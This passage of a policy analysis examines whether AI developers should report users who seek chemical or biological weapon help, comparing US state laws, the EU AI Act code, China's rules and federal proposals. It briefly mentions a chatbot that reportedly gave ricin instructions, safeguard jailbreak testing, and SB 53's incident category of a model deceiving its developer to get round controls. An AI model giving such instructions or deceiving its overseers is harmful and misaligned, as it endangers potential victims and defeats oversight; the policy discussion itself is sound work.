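Child abuse material is the easiest of these to recognise, because the image itself is illegal. Many providers find it by comparing users' files with a database of known images. Even so, NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports in 2024, and investigators have complained that many reports contain too little information to act on. Mistakes can also be serious. In 2022, The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google reported him and refused to restore his account even after the police cleared him.

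Banks have to make a harder judgement about what a customer is doing. A bank that fails to report a criminal can face a heavy penalty, while an unnecessary report does it little harm. Banks therefore file many reports mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive filing. US financial institutions submitted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

The rules on explosives precursors are probably the closest parallel to reporting AI users who seek chemical weapon information. The chemicals have ordinary uses, so a shop assistant has to judge the buyer. Warning signs include a buyer who can't explain what the product is for, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show identification. A cautious shop could easily report a gardener or a pool owner, and the 24-hour reporting deadline leaves little time to check. Over-reporting is less well documented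 for precursors than for banking, and shops' failure to recognise suspicious purchases may be just as big a problem.

A duty to report people who seek chemical or biological weapons would resemble the rules for banks and chemical sellers more than those for child abuse material. A question about a toxin is usually legal, and there is no database of known plots to compare it with, so the developer would have to judge the user's intent. If the law punished every missed case but no unnecessary reports, developers would have the same reason as banks to report too many people.

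### Should developers have a duty to report users?

Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. One reason for this is that a ban may achieve little. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used a second account, and someone banned from ChatGPT can move to another company's model. The police can investigate the person wherever they go next and compare a worrying conversation with records the developer doesn't have.

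Another reason for a legal duty to report is that companies have a conflict of interest. When a model has given a user dangerous instructions, a company that reports the user also gives the police evidence of its own failure. In the ricin case, OpenAI would have had to explain why ChatGPT answered. There is no evidence that this affected its decision, but a legal duty would make it harder for such concerns to influence any company. It would also stop companies from treating the same threat differently.

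The objection about false alarms is strong if the duty applies to every automated flag. In the worked example on filter accuracy, the police would receive twelve or thirteen harmless conversations for every harmful one. Officers would have to spend time on all of them, and they could miss a real threat.

Even an accurate report exposes messages that the user thought were private. Geist argues that a duty to report users would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch them more closely. He prefers requiring companies to disclose their reporting policies, as Bill C-34 would.

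Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, thinks even the bill goes too far. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, published in the Epoch Times, he argues that the police could receive private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. He expects companies to report harmless users as a precaution, because the bill's duties are unclear and its penalties can reach 3% of global revenue.

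Neilson's prediction isn't very convincing for the clause on police notifications, since a company could comply with that clause without reporting anyone. He has a better case against another part of the bill, which would require chatbots to interrupt users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone and refer them to suitable crisis services. The bill doesn't make clear which services are suitable, and Neilson thinks they might include the police. Department of Justice Canada's statement *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable searches and freedom of expression among the main rights the bill affects, but it is not a ruling on whether the bill violates them.

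A reporting duty could also discourage honest questions. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product may need to know quickly how toxic it is, and shouldn't have to wonder whether asking will lead to a call to the police. Novelists and toxicology students might avoid the subject too. Someone with a serious plan could switch to an open-weight model and ask questions that no developer would see.

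Supporters of a duty to report can answer much of this by limiting when it applies. For example, the law could require a report only when a human reviewer concludes that a user has both expressed an intention to hurt someone and sought practical help with a chemical or biological weapon. This rule would cover the ricin user, but not the parent, the student or, as far as the public accounts show, most of the people in the Journal's report. It should also produce few reports, since most people who ask about dangerous substances never threaten anyone.

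A narrow trigger for reporting users would miss people who hide their intentions, including any of the researchers in Anthropic's five cases who may have meant harm. But a trigger broad enough to include them would also cover much legitimate virology and drug research. Voluntary sharing with governments handles these cases better, because an intelligence agency can investigate an institution without treating each of its scientists as a criminal suspect.

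Sending reports to a specialist body would reduce the load on police. An officer in a small town can't be expected to know whether a conversation about toxins describes a realistic plan. NCMEC already sorts reports about child abuse material and passes them to the right police force, and a similar body with biologists and chemists could do the same for weapons. It could discard weak reports and notice when two companies had reported the same person. The US might not need a new agency for this, because the FBI already has specialists in weapons of mass destruction in its field offices. Any such body would need strict rules on deleting reports, or it would build up a permanent file on people who had done nothing wrong.

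The law could also limit how much a company hands over in its first report. That report might contain only the user's identity and the threatening messages, and the police would need a warrant for the rest of the account. This wouldn't satisfy people who object to any report without a judge's approval, but it would protect most of what the user had written.

Penalties are harder to design. A law could avoid defensive reporting by punishing a company only if its reviewers recognised a threat and the company failed to report it. But a company could then reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers, who would recognise fewer threats. US law on child abuse material has a similar weakness, since it requires providers to report the material they find but not to search for it. A duty to search would remove the loophole, but courts might then treat the company's monitoring as a government search,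 which in the US generally requires a warrant.

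## What does the law require, and how does self-policing compare?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union explicitly requires developers to monitor their users for signs of a weapons project. California, New York, Illinois and the EU regulate how a company plans for severe risks, what it publishes about them, and what it reports after serious harm. China's rules go further in one respect by requiring companies to act against users who break the law and to report them.

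### Three states with almost the same law

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The list of required framework topics doesn't mention filters, account reviews or bans.

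The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the developers' own idea of uplift and gives them a possible defence, since they often say that a leaked answer was already public.

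New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with almost the exact text of SB 53, and legislators then won back a few additions. The resulting law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions and takes effect at the same time, but gives developers until January 2028 to publish a framework.

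The table compares the three state laws with the EU rules described below. It draws partly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Presumed to apply over 10²⁵ |
| What large developers publish | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
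| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

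The state penalties are small. A company has to earn more than $500 million a year to count as large, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. The states' main penalty clauses also apply only to large developers. Smaller companies with frontier models must report incidents too, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

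SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Journalists aren't on that list, although The Wall Street Journal's report on ChatGPT relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies.

### Following a plan and meeting a standard

The three state laws mostly hold each company to its own plan. A standard would hold every company to the same requirement.

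Suppose one developer promises in its framework that its filter will catch 95% of harmful biology requests, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If the first developer's filter catches 90%, the developer has broken its promise and could face a fine. If the second developer's filter catches 50%, the developer could still argue that it had kept its promise. Under a common standard of, say, 85% on the same test, the first developer would pass and the second would fail.

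Enforceable plans still have some value. OpenAI's policy calls for strong safeguards before the company releases a model rated High for biology and chemistry. If OpenAI includes that promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then breaks it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which should cover a false claim about how well a filter works.

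However, a company can change its plan without anyone's approval. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish it, with the reasons, within 30 days. A company also faces less legal risk if its plan is vague or commits it to little. Google's framework lists safeguards that its response "may include", and a prosecutor would find it hard to show that Google had violated that wording.

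New York tried to reduce this problem by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe their approach. The effect of the added words will depend on New York's new AI office and its attorney general.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

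An auditor could therefore check whether a company reviews flagged accounts as it promised in its framework, but only if the framework mentions those reviews. The audit also doesn't have to include a new attempt to break the filters, so a company could pass with a weak filter if it had described the filter accurately.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped this requirement. In another analysis, the committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

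### What the EU adds

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

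The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands these short legal duties into ten detailed commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

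CBRN risk is one of the four risks that every signatory to the code must assess. The code includes anything that significantly lowers the barriers for attackers and sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers smaller attacks than the US state laws do.

For each model, a signatory goes through these steps:

1. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
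2. It tests the model, and tests whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and other attacks.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case people get round the safeguards.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the model before going ahead.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes every safeguard and its limitations.

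The company still sets its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable. But it has to justify both to a regulator, which makes a plan with no substance much riskier for the company than in California.

The code's example safeguards include filters, refusal training and access limited to vetted users. A signatory may choose others, provided its safeguards are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Refusal training alone often failed in OpenAI's tests, so a signatory hosting a model with strong biology skills would probably struggle to meet this requirement without a filter.

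The code is much less demanding about users. It requires "post-market monitoring", but its purpose is to learn about the model. The code's examples include feedback forms, bug bounties, watching public forums, and collecting information about people who break the rules. A company could do several of these without reviewing a suspicious account.

The code requires outside experts to test a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified testers. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks. This suggests that release schedules are tight, but it doesn't show a breach, since the 20-day figure is only an example and OpenAI may have given other testers longer.

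Many of the code's requirements refer to the "state of the art", so when one company develops a better method, regulators can expect more of the others. The code also encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, which matters to the scientists whose questions the filters block.

### China's duty to report users

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. They ban content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, but don't have a separate category for chemical or biological weapons.

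Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem (for instance, by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers someone using the service for illegal activity must warn them, restrict their account, or suspend or end their access. It must also keep records and report the matter. The penalties come mainly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and regulators can order a provider to suspend its service.

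The duty depends on discovering illegal activity. Planning a poisoning would clearly qualify, but a student's question about how a toxin works probably wouldn't. The scientists in Anthropic's misuse report would be difficult cases in any country because their research may have been entirely legal.

This law also illustrates the privacy objection to reporting duties. Illegal activity in China can include political speech, so a duty to report it can expose dissidents as well as would-be poisoners.

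China's rules cover public services in mainland China, so they do little about Chinese models used abroad. They don't apply, for example, to someone in Europe who runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at home. China may have the strictest reporting duty for hosted chatbots, while its developers release some of the most capable models that nobody can monitor.

### Duty by duty

This table separates what the law requires from what companies do by choice. "Own plan" means a company must do something only if its published framework commits it to do so.

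| Duty | US state laws | EU | China | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Required, but the company chooses the tests | Required, to a state-of-the-art level | Security assessment for services that could influence public opinion | Tests of major models |
| Filters | Own plan | Adequate safeguards required; filters are one example | Must stop illegal content once discovered | OpenAI and Anthropic filter their strongest public models; xAI filters some surfaces |
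| Monitoring of users | Own plan | Monitoring of the model required, not of each user | No explicit duty to search for weapons projects | Automated and human review |
| Bans | Own plan | Not specified | Warning, restriction or loss of access required for illegal use | At the company's discretion |
| Reporting of incidents | Required after catastrophic harm and a few other events | Required after serious harm, including one death | Illegal content must be reported | Some public threat reports |
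| Reporting of users | Not required | Not in the AI Act or code | Required for illegal activity | At the company's discretion |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | No equivalent annual audit | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors |

Most of the monitoring described earlier is therefore voluntary in the US. OpenAI could stop reviewing flagged accounts without breaking a state AI law, as long as its framework didn't promise the reviews and the company didn't mislead the public about them. No law in the table sets a minimum recall for a biology filter, a maximum false alarm rate, or a deadline for a person to review a flagged conversation.

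The EU entry on reporting users needs qualifying because AI developers may already have to report some users there under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law. The article requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but it isn't settled whether a chatbot conversation counts as hosting.

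### Would the ChatGPT answers have been a reportable incident?

The exchanges the Journal reported in July 2026 took place the previous summer, before SB 53 came into force. To see how the laws would work, suppose the exchanges had happened in 2027 instead.

In the most serious known case, a user got instructions for ricin and then reportedly threatened their parents. Pearl thought the Journal's account strongly implied that the exchanges were real uses of ChatGPT rather than organised tests. No resulting attack is known.

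For California's law to apply, the model must have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. OpenAI is a large developer, but the accounts don't identify the model that answered, and a small, fast one might have fallen below that threshold.

If the model is covered, the next question is whether there was a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
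- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or hurt.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the second could apply, and it requires harm. Without any known harm, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, however accurate the answers were.

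The result would probably be the same if the user had killed both parents, because two deaths are far below the threshold of more than 50. A regulator could perhaps argue that a failed mass attack counts even if it killed only a few people, because the law refers to "harm resulting from the materialization" of a catastrophic risk. But a plan to poison two people wouldn't qualify under that reading either. OpenAI could also argue that the ricin instructions were already public in a similar form, though it is unclear whether a chatbot's ordered, personalised answer is "substantially similar" to scattered facts online.

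The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either. It covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and a user's threat isn't a critical safety incident by itself.

New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so the answers are the same. Both states give companies 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. This shorter deadline makes no difference if there is no incident to report.

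The EU's AI Act counts one person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The exchanges alone still wouldn't qualify. If a parent had died, a company following the code would have to report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. It would also have to report if it suspected a link "with reasonable likelihood". For serious harm to health, the limit is 15 days.

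The code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The ricin exchange looks like one, since the user had apparently received instructions and named the victims. A near miss doesn't require an incident report, but if it seriously undermined OpenAI's case that the model's risks were acceptable, OpenAI would have to update its model report and give the AI Office the new version. One leaked answer might not undermine that case enough, but dozens of accurate ones probably would.

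| What followed the answer | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| No known harm | No report | No incident report, but possibly an updated model report |
| One person died | Almost certainly no report | Report within 10 days |
| More than 50 people died after expert-level help | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, unless the information was already public | Report within 10 days |

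Even the EU report would go to AI regulators, not the police. It would describe the harm, the model's part in it and, later, the inputs and failures that led to it. The code doesn't require the report to name the user. But if the Digital Services Act applied to ChatGPT, the threat to the parents would be a strong reason to alert the police at once.

The state laws therefore don't cover the most plausible harm from these answers, the poisoning of a few people. They also don't cover leaks that haven't hurt anyone yet, which is when a warning could do the most good. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. An empty summary would mean that nobody had reported a catastrophe, but it would be very little evidence that the filters worked.

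### What Washington has proposed

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

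In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

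The Accord could bring outside audits a year before Illinois requires them. It would be most useful for monitoring if the January standards covered what happens after a filter flags someone: how fast a person reviews the case, how often reviewers overturn the flag, and who decides whether to call the police. Standards that covered only security and management structure would not change how companies handle these cases. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may suffer bad publicity, but the published terms don't mention a fine.

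Congress has three larger proposals before it, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would affect monitoring in different ways:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The new regulator could still learn how well filters work through its evaluations, and might block a model whose safeguards failed badly.
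- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Regulators could refuse approval until a biology filter passed their tests. This would give them the most influence before release, but many monitoring failures appear only after ordinary users arrive.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could potentially see how staff handle flagged accounts, which a one-off test of the model can't show. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

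The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is unclear whether this would cover a chatbot that answers a poisoner's question, because the poisoner is the one who harms the victim. If it did, companies would have a strong financial reason to improve their filters, and also to block more questions about legitimate biology.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer. The Trump administration has pushed for a single national law to replace what *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls a "fragmented patchwork" of state rules. The Illinois law already allows for this to some extent, because a developer may be able to follow a federal rule instead if it is at least as strict on incident reports and audits.

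### Should there be binding standards?

The main argument for binding standards is that a company bears the full financial cost of a strict filter but only part of the harm from an attack. Biologists blocked by the filter complain and may cancel their subscriptions, while the victims of an attack may never have used the product. A company that spends more on safeguards than its competitors can also lose customers to them. A common minimum standard would reduce this competitive pressure, at least among the companies it covered.

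Standards would also make comparisons between companies possible. Nobody can currently compare OpenAI's recall and precision figures with Anthropic's flag rates. If a public body ran the same confidential test on every major model, customers and governments could see which companies' filters caught more harmful requests and which blocked fewer legitimate questions. California's legislators accepted part of this argument, writing in SB 53 that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

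Companies' best argument for discretion is that they can change their safeguards quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch. A regulator that had to approve each change could leave a known weakness unfixed for weeks, and an annual audit might examine a filter that the company had already replaced. Legislatures are slower still. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and the first audits can't begin until 2028.

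This is a good reason not to write particular technologies into law. A 2025 rule that required a separate classifier to check finished answers might have discouraged newer methods that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes. The argument is weaker against a rule about results. A regulator could set a minimum score on a regularly updated test and let companies change their filters as long as they still passed.

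A badly designed score could do harm, though. If a law required filters to catch 99% of harmful requests but set no limit on false alarms, a company could comply by blocking all biology requests, as Fable 5's first filter nearly did. Any standard would therefore need to measure both missed harmful requests and false alarms, and to let vetted scientists through.

Secrecy is a more difficult issue because attackers can practice on a published test and learn from a published threshold how far they can go. The existing laws deal with this by letting companies redact public documents to protect public safety. California and New York also exempt incident reports from public records laws, and signatories of the EU code give the AI Office an unredacted framework. A regulator can therefore check a safeguard without publishing it. The public would still have to trust the regulator, and every additional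 copy of a sensitive document could leak.

Companies also have most of the expertise. They know their models, see the live traffic and can pay more than a government office. Latham & Watkins warn that few auditors will have both formal audit experience and knowledge of AI safety, and that requiring financial independence will reduce the number further. In the first years, some audits may be little more than paperwork checks.

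But governments have knowledge that companies lack. Intelligence agencies are better able to judge which states have weapons programmes, and public laboratories employ specialists in dangerous pathogens. The UK AI Security Institute's work on ChatGPT agent is good evidence that a public body can test these systems well when a company gives it enough access.

On balance, there is a stronger case for binding rules on results and reporting than on methods. Companies should be free to choose and change their filters, but there is little reason to let each one choose its own tests, score them and decide whether to publish the results. Small developers and open-weight models would need separate treatment.

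A modest change would be to require developers to report serious near misses to a regulator in confidence. After the ricin exchange, OpenAI would have reported what the model had answered, why the safeguards had failed and what it had changed, without naming the user. If several companies reported similar failures, the regulator could warn the rest. The rule would have to reward companies for looking for failures, because a developer with good detection would find and report more of them than one that never checked, and could appear less safe as a result.
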